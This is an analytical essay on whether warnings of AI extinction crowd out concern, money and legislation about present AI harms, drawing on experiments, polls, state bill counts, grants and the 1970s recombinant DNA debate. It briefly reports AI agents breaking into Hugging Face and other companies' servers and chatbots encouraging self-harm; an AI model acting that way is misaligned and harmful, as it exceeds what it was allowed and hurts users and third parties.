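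However, the usual way of measuring the public agenda makes such a result likely. Pollsters ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, and most people name one. When more of them answer "the war", fewer answer "the deficit", even if nobody has become less concerned about the deficit. The answers can show that an issue's share has fallen, but they can't show whether people have also become less concerned about it.

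The psychologist Elke Weber argued in 2006 that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Weber was writing about climate change, a slow and distant danger that people worry about less when they face more immediate ones. If AI risks work the same way, people who worry about losing their jobs should worry less about extinction. The distraction hypothesis predicts the reverse, that worry about extinction will reduce worry about immediate harms.

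The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a good opportunity to test whether fear of one threat reduces concern about others, because it worried so many people so suddenly. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), they reported little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

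Sisco and colleagues distinguished worry from attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023). As people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less to climate change. But they didn't worry less about climate change, and those who became more worried about the pandemic tended to become more worried about the climate as well. Attention seems to be limited in a way that worry is not.

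Concern about one AI risk may affect concern about another more than concern about a virus affects concern about the climate, because AI risks come from the same technology and often from the same companies. Someone who learns that a company lost control of its AI agents has a reason to doubt its assurances about its hiring software too. But stories about the two risks compete for space in the same technology section, so one could also draw more attention away from the other.

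### An experiment with headlines

The most direct test for AI is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting any answers. This prevents researchers from searching the results afterward for the most striking comparison.

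In the experiments, some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about harm it does now, such as discrimination and misinformation, and others saw headlines about its benefits. The participants then judged both catastrophic and present dangers, including how likely each was and how large its impact would be.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. On some measures, concern about present harms rose. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, even after reading about catastrophe. Much of this gap arose because they thought catastrophe was less likely than biased decisions or lost jobs, which are already happening, although they rated its impact higher.

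This is strong evidence about what people think, because with so many participants, a drop in concern large enough to matter politically would very probably have shown up. Arvind Narayanan, who had once believed the distraction argument, wrote after the paper came out that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said only that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. That qualification is useful because showing people some headlines once does not test for several kinds of distraction.

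King and colleagues found that the effect of news articles on what people posted online had vanished by the sixth day. If the effect of one headline fades that quickly, an experiment with a single exposure can't show what happens to someone who hears about extinction every day for a month. The headlines also carried less weight than the warnings of September 2026, when a researcher who had quit his job explained on television why he was afraid.

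A bigger problem is that the researchers' questionnaire asked every participant about both extinction and bias. In ordinary life, crowding out would mostly happen because people hear about extinction and hear nothing about bias. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two, so extinction could have taken a larger share of their concern without lowering the concern they reported about other risks.

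Concern is also different from action, since a person can remain very concerned about discrimination in lending but give this year's donation to a group that works on extinction risk. A tougher experiment could send people several extinction stories a week for a month, then ask what, if anything, worries them, without first naming any risks. It could also give each person ten dollars to divide among charities that work on different AI problems.

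Finally, the participants were members of the public, not specialists. If a few hundred lawyers, foundation officers and legislative aides moved from one problem to the other, a survey of the public would not detect it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to treat AI as humanlike, likewise accepts that the Zurich result counts against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

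### Which warnings move people

Campaigners have compared AI risks with one another more directly, to learn which ones will get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and about children had the most potential to mobilize people, while those about extinction had the least in every demographic group.

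Trippenbach and colleagues gave three psychological reasons why people may respond less to warnings of AI catastrophe than to present harms. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, so they tend to dismiss a message that everyone will die. They underestimate exponential growth, which makes a rapid rise in AI abilities seem unrealistic. And they engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, such as a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot, than with an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

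They also found that people hardly ever searched online for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blamed ChatGPT.

The paper is advocacy as well as research. Its writers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they openly want to mobilize the public behind laws that reduce AI risk. They also believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had little reason to want the extinction message to fail. But they did have a reason to prefer a new strategy over the old one, so the gap between themes could be smaller in a test by people with no strategy to promote.

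If they are right, warnings about extinction are unlikely to distract people from other AI risks, at least among the general public. Their results don't conflict with the Zurich experiments, in which headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe, because such headlines can raise concern and still have less effect than messages about jobs.

Their prediction that much of the public might be unable to engage with warnings of extinction has held up less well. Less than a year later, large majorities told pollsters they were worried about extinction. One possible reason is that the hacks of 2026 were the concrete example that earlier warnings had lacked.

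Engagious (2026), a company that tests messages, found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals in its research included a kill switch, tighter export controls on AI chips and more say for citizens over data centers. The company had also tried to persuade people to worry by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. This worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives.

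Support for these policies evidently doesn't depend on fear of extinction, since people who don't believe the extinction warnings also want regulation. This is a problem both for people who think the warnings are necessary to get laws passed and for people who think the warnings have created an artificial demand for regulation.

### What the polls show

Poll results about AI depend heavily on the wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one. In all five, however, more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one. Comparisons over time are most reliable when a pollster repeats the same question.

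Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said "more concerned" rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, while people were discovering ChatGPT and the first wave of extinction warnings was in the news. Since then the share has stayed between 50% and 52%, most recently in June 2026. Downs expected alarm to fade as people learned what a solution would cost, but this concern has lasted three years.

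Worry about specific harms grew during the same period. The share of Americans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a larger rise in less time, with the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rising from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. These worries grew while company leaders kept talking about extinction. They might have grown faster without that talk, but there is no sign that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's risks.

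After the warnings of September 2026, pollsters asked about extinction in several ways. The table lists three questions by date. YouGov asked the first, about technology in general, months before the warnings. The second comes from a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults conducted by Public First and reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The third comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

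| Date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| September 13–15, 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher, including 37% significant or almost certain |
| Published September 30, 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

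The rise from 41 to 73 looks steep, but it doesn't measure the effect of the warnings because the question wording also changed between the dates. "Will cause the end" describes a certain outcome, while "could potentially threaten" describes a possible one, so a person who sees a 1% chance can reasonably express concern under the second wording. The word "moderate" also attracts people who have no firm view.

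YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, the share hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. President Trump had called the alarm a hoax, which probably mattered, but the message tests suggest that conservatives were already unmoved by warnings from AI executives.

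This split offers a rough test of the distraction hypothesis. If fear of extinction uses up concern, liberals should have become less worried about AI's other risks. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in an *Economist* poll from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Liberals, whose fear of extinction grew most, mostly belong to the party most concerned about AI's risks. But the question combined all the risks, so some Democrats may have been thinking mainly of extinction.

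Quinnipiac's questions about everyday life are a better test of this. In the September poll, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Between the two polls, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Coxon's warning led the news for days. If talk of extinction made people worry less about ordinary harm, that percentage should have fallen.

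An Associated Press poll from early October asked people to rate several government priorities separately. About 8 in 10 adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP that jobs were his main concern and that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock.

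The polls are also evidence against the *Nature* editors' fear that extinction talk would weaken the case for regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported that when people had to choose, 81% said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% chose innovation.

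The public can evidently accept warnings about AI without coming to trust the people who issue them. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the critics whom Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argued that companies talk about extinction to look responsible. If so, the plan is failing, because 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of respondents to the *Politico* poll thought that these leaders sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

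Wording matters just as much when pollsters ask what people want done about AI. Public First offered two choices, and 48% said that AI was good enough and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Many of the 48% in the Public First poll would probably have preferred a slowdown if offered one, so a senator who quotes that figure as support for a pause is probably overstating it.

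Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Although the dramatic story that month was about machines escaping human control, 52% were more concerned about humans and 33% about AI agents. Another 12% gave no opinion.

The question doesn't neatly separate present harms from existential risk. Misuse includes both a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus and a thief who clones a voice, while autonomous agents include both a future takeover and the hacks that agents had already carried out. The result does show that the catastrophe in the headlines hadn't come to dominate people's view of AI risk. But because respondents had to choose one fear, the poll measures each fear's share of answers, and a single poll can't show whether those shares were changing. If 20% had chosen autonomous agents in June, misuse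 might have lost a substantial share by September without anyone becoming less afraid of it. To find out, Quinnipiac would have to repeat the question and also let people rate each fear separately.

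## Whether some AI risks lose money, staff and legislative time to others

People who read warnings of extinction in the Zurich experiments went on worrying about bias, since people can worry about both risks at once. Institutions have limited money, staff and hearing time, so claim 4 is more plausible for them than for the public.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that catastrophic AI risks take money, staff and legislative time from present harms. Catastrophic risks did take up most of the program at the 2023 AI safety summit. Since then, the clearest setback on present harms has been the loss of broad legal protection against biased automated decisions, but a change of government in Washington and industry opposition explain that loss better than talk of extinction does. Laws on other present harms, such as deepfakes and unsafe chatbots, multiplied in the same years.

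### How much an institution can hold

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete. They thought that each arena where people debate problems, such as a newsroom or a legislature, has a "carrying capacity" that limits how many it can deal with at once, since newspapers have limited space and committees have limited hearing days. A problem needs fresh drama to keep its place. Success in one arena also helps in others, because hearings make news and news leads to hearings.

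Hilgartner and Bosk sorted problems into three levels, according to a summary by Geels and Penna quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*. A few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups keep working on them, and most stay on the margins. Extinction was a celebrity problem in September 2026, while biased hiring software has been in the middle group for years. A problem in the middle group can keep some attention when the headlines change, but not if it loses the people who work on it.

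When an agenda is full, a new problem has to displace another, but not necessarily the one most closely related to it. Suppose a committee has time for 40 hearings a year, including three on AI bias and one on human extinction from AI. After a warning about extinction, it wants four on that topic. It could make room by dropping the three on bias or three on highways. Only dropping the bias hearings would be the crowding out that critics of catastrophe talk fear.

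Studies of television news suggest that attention to one risk more often raises attention to related risks than reduces it. Djerf-Pierre (2012), in *When attention drives attention*, examined every environmental story on the main news program of Swedish public television from 1961 to 2010. When one kind of environmental problem got more coverage, the others tended to get more as well. Another Djerf-Pierre study from the same year, covering 30 years of television news, found that news about the economy and war displaced environmental news in times of crisis. If AI coverage works the same way, stories about a recession are more likely to displace stories about biased hiring than stories about AI causing human extinction are.

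Environmental groups are a closer comparison for agencies and foundations, because they too have budgets and staff to divide. Conservationists complained for years that climate change had taken over their movement. One British lobbyist said campaigners could get a meeting with the prime minister about climate, but not even one with the environment secretary about biodiversity.

*Paving the way or crowding out?* (Boscarino, 2015) tested the complaint on eight national groups in the United States. Boscarino used archived websites to count the issues each group worked on between 1998 and 2013, read the financial statements of groups that itemized their spending, and interviewed staff. The prediction, based partly on the idea of carrying capacity, was that the groups' agendas would shrink once climate came first. Instead, five of the eight worked on significantly more issues afterward, and the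 other three showed no significant change.

The Environmental Defense Fund's accounts show how other issues could lose budget share while still gaining money. In the late 1990s it spent $6.1 million of an $18.7 million program budget on climate. By 2013 it was spending about $47 million of $101 million. The share for everything else fell from about two-thirds to just over half, but the amount more than quadrupled before adjusting for inflation, from about $12.6 million to about $54 million.

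A group can keep the same issues listed on its website while its work on them changes, though. Boscarino found that groups began to describe their older causes in terms of climate, so that a campaign to protect wild land became a campaign to store carbon. Work on AI bias could likewise continue only as a chapter in a safety report. The Environmental Defense Fund could also expand all its work because its income grew fivefold, whereas a group with a flat budget would have had to cut something.

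### The summit and the institute

A summit can cover fewer topics than a foundation can fund, and the strongest argument that some AI risks crowd out others concerns the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that the summit and the G7's talks on AI that year put speculative disasters ahead of harm that researchers had already documented. They call the result a "visibility gap". To show what the governments were missing, they collected 167 papers on the risks of foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products, and sorted the risks into 14 categories. A large share of the papers were about bias and discrimination.

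The papers show that researchers knew a lot about present harms by 2023, but Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not count what the governments discussed. The summit's program shows some of what they discussed. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects connected with catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together.

The organizers said in advance that they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle them. This division of work is reasonable for a short meeting, because one country's courts can deal with a biased benefits system, while a dangerous model can do damage anywhere. But it works only if those bodies and governments have the money and authority to handle the risks left to them.

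Britain used this argument again when it changed the remit of the institute it had set up around the summit. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would work on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the interior ministry on criminal misuse, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

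Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle's own department would deal with bias through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on checking that AI systems are safe to adopt. Kyle ended the letter by saying that the institute would keep studying the risk that danger could come from the models themselves, not only from people who misuse them.

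The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said he was "deeply concerned". Kyle insisted that the AI Security Institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If Hogarth was right, few staff had been working on bias, so dropping it from the mandate took few people away from that work.

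The new remit selects risks by whether they are crime or security problems, not by whether the harm is present or future. The institute gained a team to work on fraud and images of child abuse, which are present harms. The remit no longer includes bias because it is not the kind of crime or security problem that the government wanted the institute to study.

There is also little sign that fear of extinction caused the change. Kyle announced it days after the Paris summit and presented it as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Fortune (2025) discussed the announcement alongside the American turn away from caution. Kyle gave security and public expectations as the reasons and left loss of control over AI to the end of the letter, though he would probably have put it first if he had feared extinction.

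Talk of catastrophe may have mattered earlier, when the institute began. Alarm in 2023 led Britain to set up a well-staffed public body for testing advanced models, but no equivalent for testing welfare or hiring software. Work on bias missed a chance to gain staff, though it didn't lose any. Kyle said that work would continue through a competition but gave no figures for its budget or staff, so there is little reason in the letter to think it is comparable to the institute.

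### What state legislatures passed

State legislatures are the best place to look for a trade-off between AI risks in the United States, because they have passed far more AI laws than Congress and many meet for only part of the year. If legislators had focused on extinction instead of other AI risks, they would probably have passed many more laws on advanced models and far fewer on everyday harm.

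The number of state AI bills has grown quickly. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by MultiState, a company that tracks state bills, counts fewer than 200 in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and about 1,200 in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, puts the 2026 total above 1,500. Few of these bills become law; in 2025 governors signed 144 of 1,208, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

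No tracker covers every subject in the same way, so the table below combines several. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) has bill counts up to summer 2025, and its *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* has the year's total of deepfake laws. The other two counts come from reports by New York University researchers, *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists the states with laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models.

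| Subject | Period | Bills and laws | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 2025 | 301 bills by summer, 67 laws by the end of the year | MultiState |
| AI in health care | 2025, to summer | 83 bills, 9 laws | MultiState |
| Companion chatbots | 2026, to July 1 | More than 100 bills, 14 laws | Brennen |
| Broad laws against discrimination by AI | 2025 | Dozens of bills, no laws | Brennen and colleagues |
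| Safety of frontier models | To October 2026 | Laws in three states | American Enterprise Institute |

Nearly half of the AI laws passed in 2025 dealt with deepfakes, and most of those covered fake sexual images. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of frontier models. Concern about extinction has clearly not crowded out other risks in legislation, although laws against fake nude pictures also have few open opponents.

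Counting laws makes some subjects look more important than they are, because a one-page amendment to a criminal code counts as much as a law that covers an entire industry. Only 28 of the 2025 laws put any requirements on private companies. California's safety law for frontier models may matter more than a dozen deepfake laws. The counts are still useful for judging how legislators divided their time.

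Bills proposed in 2025 dealt with automated decisions and work more than twice as often as with advanced AI. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills from that year that could affect private companies and sorted them by topic. Employment made up 9.6% of the topics, and "high-risk" systems, which help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing, made up 11.7%. AI safety and frontier models together made up 8.3%.

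Almost none of the 24 broad bills on high-risk AI passed. Nineteen never got beyond introduction, and no state enacted a new standalone law of that kind. Something more urgent could have crowded out the bills that stalled at introduction, but there were too few bills on frontier models to have taken up the time these bills needed, and there is direct evidence of another cause. Gluck and colleagues describe opposition from industry and free-market groups, who warned that such laws would stifle innovation and weaken the country against its competitors. Virginia's legislature passed a broad bill, but the governor vetoed it. Connecticut's senators cut a similar bill down to little more than disclosure requirements, and it still failed.

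Brennen and colleagues think legislators moved away from the issue of discrimination partly because of the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programs. In 2026, after Colorado cut back its own law, Brennen described a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws may also have influenced which subjects replaced bias in state legislatures. Under the order, federal preemption was to spare state laws on child safety and data centers. By July 2026, states had passed 28 laws on data centers and 14 on companion chatbots, eight of the latter in states that Republicans fully controlled. Only two states had passed chatbot laws in 2025. Brennen thinks several highly publicized deaths and rising electricity bills would have drawn attention to both subjects anyway, but that the order probably made them safer choices.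 Any legislative time that bias lost went mostly to other present harms.

The federal record supports the same conclusion, since Biden's broad order came amid warnings of extinction and ended with a change of president. Language about a new era may still have contributed, but in the hopeful form that Trump's order used. Opponents of state bills also appealed to the AI race. Talk of victory is therefore a more likely cause of the neglect of bias than the talk of doom that critics blame.

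"Collapse" also overstates what happened to workers and patients. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) found that new state laws still require audits and impose duties to prevent discrimination. Brennen counted at least six new laws in 2026 on how health insurers use AI, and found that Connecticut and Nebraska had restricted the use of AI for dynamic pricing. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a bill that California legislators sent to Governor Newsom. It would stop employers from relying only on software to fire or discipline someone, and would require a person to corroborate the result when they rely mainly on software. No other state has such a ban. Workers can get protection one kind of decision at a time, although a law about firing does not help a rejected tenant.

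### Money for work on present harms

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical dangers above existing harms takes money and legislators' attention away from those harms. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the side that worries about extinction, checked that claim at the end of the year using data from grants, Google searches, Twitter followers, new policies and the history of environmentalism.

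Grunewald looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large funders of work on present harms. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On November 1, 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

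These figures rule out a sudden collapse but little else. They cover three small organizations, and foundations often spend months deciding on a grant, so some of the 2023 money may reflect views formed before the warnings. In 2021, MacArthur also awarded the Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over two years. Grunewald's list shows no renewal, so the institute's combined income from the two foundations may have fallen. The list has no figures for organizations that work on extinction, so it can show that the amount of money for present harms held up, but not whether its share did.

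Grunewald used search data from January 2022 onward to estimate how searches about extinction affected searches for particular harms, critics and organizations, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches about copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald acknowledged that the model left out likely causes and called the evidence weak. Prominent critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of warnings as before it.

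Grunewald concluded that concern about extinction had probably not reduced attention or resources for present harms so far, but the data stop about nine months after the pause letter. They can't show whether a foundation that renewed a grant in 2023 renewed it again in 2026, or whether young lawyers and engineers chose AI safety jobs over the civil rights jobs they would once have taken. A fair test would track how much the same funders gave to work on extinction risk and on present harms over several years.

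Whittaker and Bender are also celebrities in Hilgartner and Bosk's sense. Reporters covering warnings of extinction needed someone who disagreed, and Whittaker and Bender were the obvious people to call. A legal aid office that helps people whom software has wrongly cut off from benefits does not get press attention this way.

### Tools that serve both

The trade-off shrinks when one rule or office can deal with several risks, and independent audits are the clearest example. The Illinois law on frontier models, which the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large developers to have an outside organization audit them every year. By mid-September 2026, Newsom had signed California bills on chatbots and on independent audits.

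Whatever the risk, an auditor needs access to the system, records that the company can't alter, protection from being fired for unwelcome findings, and someone with the power to act on those findings. Only the test differs. To check hiring software, an auditor might run 100 male and 100 female applicants with similar qualifications through it. If the software passes 50 of the men and 30 of the women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% that American regulators use as a warning sign. To check a frontier model, a different specialist might test whether it helps a novice plan a cyberattack. A state that has written rules on access and independence for one audit can reuse them for the other.

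A government can't easily move specialists from one AI risk to another, because someone who knows employment law usually can't assess a cyberattack. Auditors also check little beyond what the law lists, so if it lists only catastrophic risks, their audits will do little about bias.

The same is true of incident reports. California and New York require frontier developers to tell regulators about critical safety incidents. An office that also received reports on chatbots might notice that the same weakness, such as safeguards that fail in long conversations, led one chatbot to encourage self-harm and another to explain how to make a poison. An office that collects reports only of near-catastrophes would miss the self-harm case, which is likely to happen much more often and could warn of the poison case. Connecticut adopted the frontier laws' whistleblower protections without their other provisions.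 Employees who know they can speak safely may report a hidden bias problem as readily as a dangerous experiment, if the law covers both.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, is the most general of these tools. A company that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent its chatbot from hurting a teenager and its agents from breaking into other companies' servers. In 2025, nearly a quarter of the bills with duties for industry dealt with liability and accountability, but some of them reduce liability. Utah, for example, gives companies that sell mental health chatbots a legal defense if they keep a written policy on how they manage the chatbots.

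Liability is weak against bias because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they don't know to sue. Eight of the laws and regulations that Gluck and colleagues examined require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or when AI has helped decide something about them, which gives people a chance to use their existing rights. Liability is even weaker against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Courts can still make companies pay for smaller failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but the largest risks need tests before a model is released.

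## Earlier cases: biotechnology and the internet

For years, scientists, journalists and politicians said that genetic engineering and the internet were each starting a new era. They made many of the promises and warnings that they now make about AI, and enough time has passed to check how those turned out. This section covers how people described each technology, what policy followed, and which risks governments overlooked.

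### The scientists who stopped

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. A bacterium that receives this DNA copies the new genes whenever it divides and may start producing something it never made before, such as human insulin.

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with genes from a virus that can cause tumors. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried about those genes getting into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in human intestines. Berg held off because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a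 letter in *Science* asking everyone to stop the worrying experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but they all complied with the request.

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast, with about 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days most of them agreed that the research should resume under strict rules. One rule required "biological containment", the use of bacteria so weak that they would die outside a test tube. The organizers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and changes to human genes.

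Scientists hoped the Asilomar meeting would reassure people, but TIME's April 1977 cover story *Doomsday* reported that it did the opposite. Newspapers that had ignored the subject ran scare headlines. Some critics objected to scientists policing themselves, and one joked that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months after the meeting.

*Doomsday* also quotes a speaker who compared the moment to the splitting of the atom and said that the genie was out of the bottle. It reports that supporters of the research saw a way to a "new promised land" of cheap vaccines and perhaps a cure for cancer. Both sides described the technology as epochal. But TIME did not count headlines, and it was not a neutral judge of other people's exaggeration, since it used "Doomsday" in its own title.

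### Cambridge takes a vote

On June 23, 1976, the City Council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory for this research. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) describes a play in which actors re-created the hearing in the same room. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was an old enemy of Harvard's. TIME quoted him as saying, "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein."

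The council met again on July 7 and voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to *Current Opinion* in Science for the People, a magazine of radical scientists. It also set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a physician and a former councillor.

The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it unanimously found that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The council made nearly all the board's recommendations law the next month. TIME wrote that the council had overridden Vellucci, but according to the Crimson, he voted for the research along with everyone else.

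The ordinance that the Cambridge City Council adopted required each institution to write a manual of its procedures, give laboratory technicians seats on the committees that reviewed experiments, and provide workers with specific safety training. These requirements went beyond the federal guidelines (National Library of Medicine). Residents had heard talk of Frankenstein in June, but by winter they were discussing training and paperwork because the board had time to ask what could go wrong.

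Many people in Cambridge now credit the dispute with the city's success in biotechnology. Cambridge Day calls the ordinance the country's first local law on genetic experiments and says that the debate led to the boom in biotechnology companies in Kendall Square. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler argues that these local events greatly affected the American industry. This is plausible, since a company that knows the rules can plan around them and reassure its investors. But Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies to Cambridge in any case. Genentech, the first famous biotechnology company, grew in South San Francisco, which had no such ordinance in the 1970s.

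### Guidelines, and bills that failed

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, released its guidelines on the day of the first Cambridge hearing, 16 months after Asilomar. They banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and assigned the rest to levels of physical containment from P1 to P4. Putting harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli* required only standard laboratory practice (P1). Work with animal tumor viruses required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out (P4). Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that, on average, only one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory.

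The NIH could enforce these rules by cutting off a laboratory's money, but it could not do this to companies that paid for their own research. Closing this gap was one of the main purposes of the bills that followed.

Kennedy had already tried to set up a commission to study new biomedical science, and the Senate passed that bill in May 1976, but it died in the House. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, counted 14 different bills on recombinant DNA between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978. Kennedy's 1977 bill would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, send inspectors and fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. The milder House bill was a two-year stopgap that would have extended the NIH's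 safety requirements to private research, according to a summary by Zimmerman, a congressional staff member, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*.

None of the 14 bills became law. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that while Congress was debating, new findings had convinced several of the people who first raised the alarm that the work was safe, and they were lobbying against the strictest provisions. The benefits were also becoming visible. In 1978, scientists produced human insulin in bacteria. Spivak and colleagues think these benefits may have outweighed the ethical concerns, which never worried a majority of Congress.

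The bills also faced a fight over preemption, much like the recent one over state AI laws. Many scientists feared that a federal law would let cities impose stricter limits than its own. Harvard lobbied for a clause that would override local rules, and withdrew its support from one House bill when an amendment weakened that clause, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Some professors who believed the public had a right to check their research kept quiet while the university lobbied.

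Some states and cities passed laws, although the National Library of Medicine's history says that no federal, state or local proposal was enacted. Spivak and colleagues list statutes in Maryland and New York and regulations in six towns and cities, including Berkeley and Princeton.

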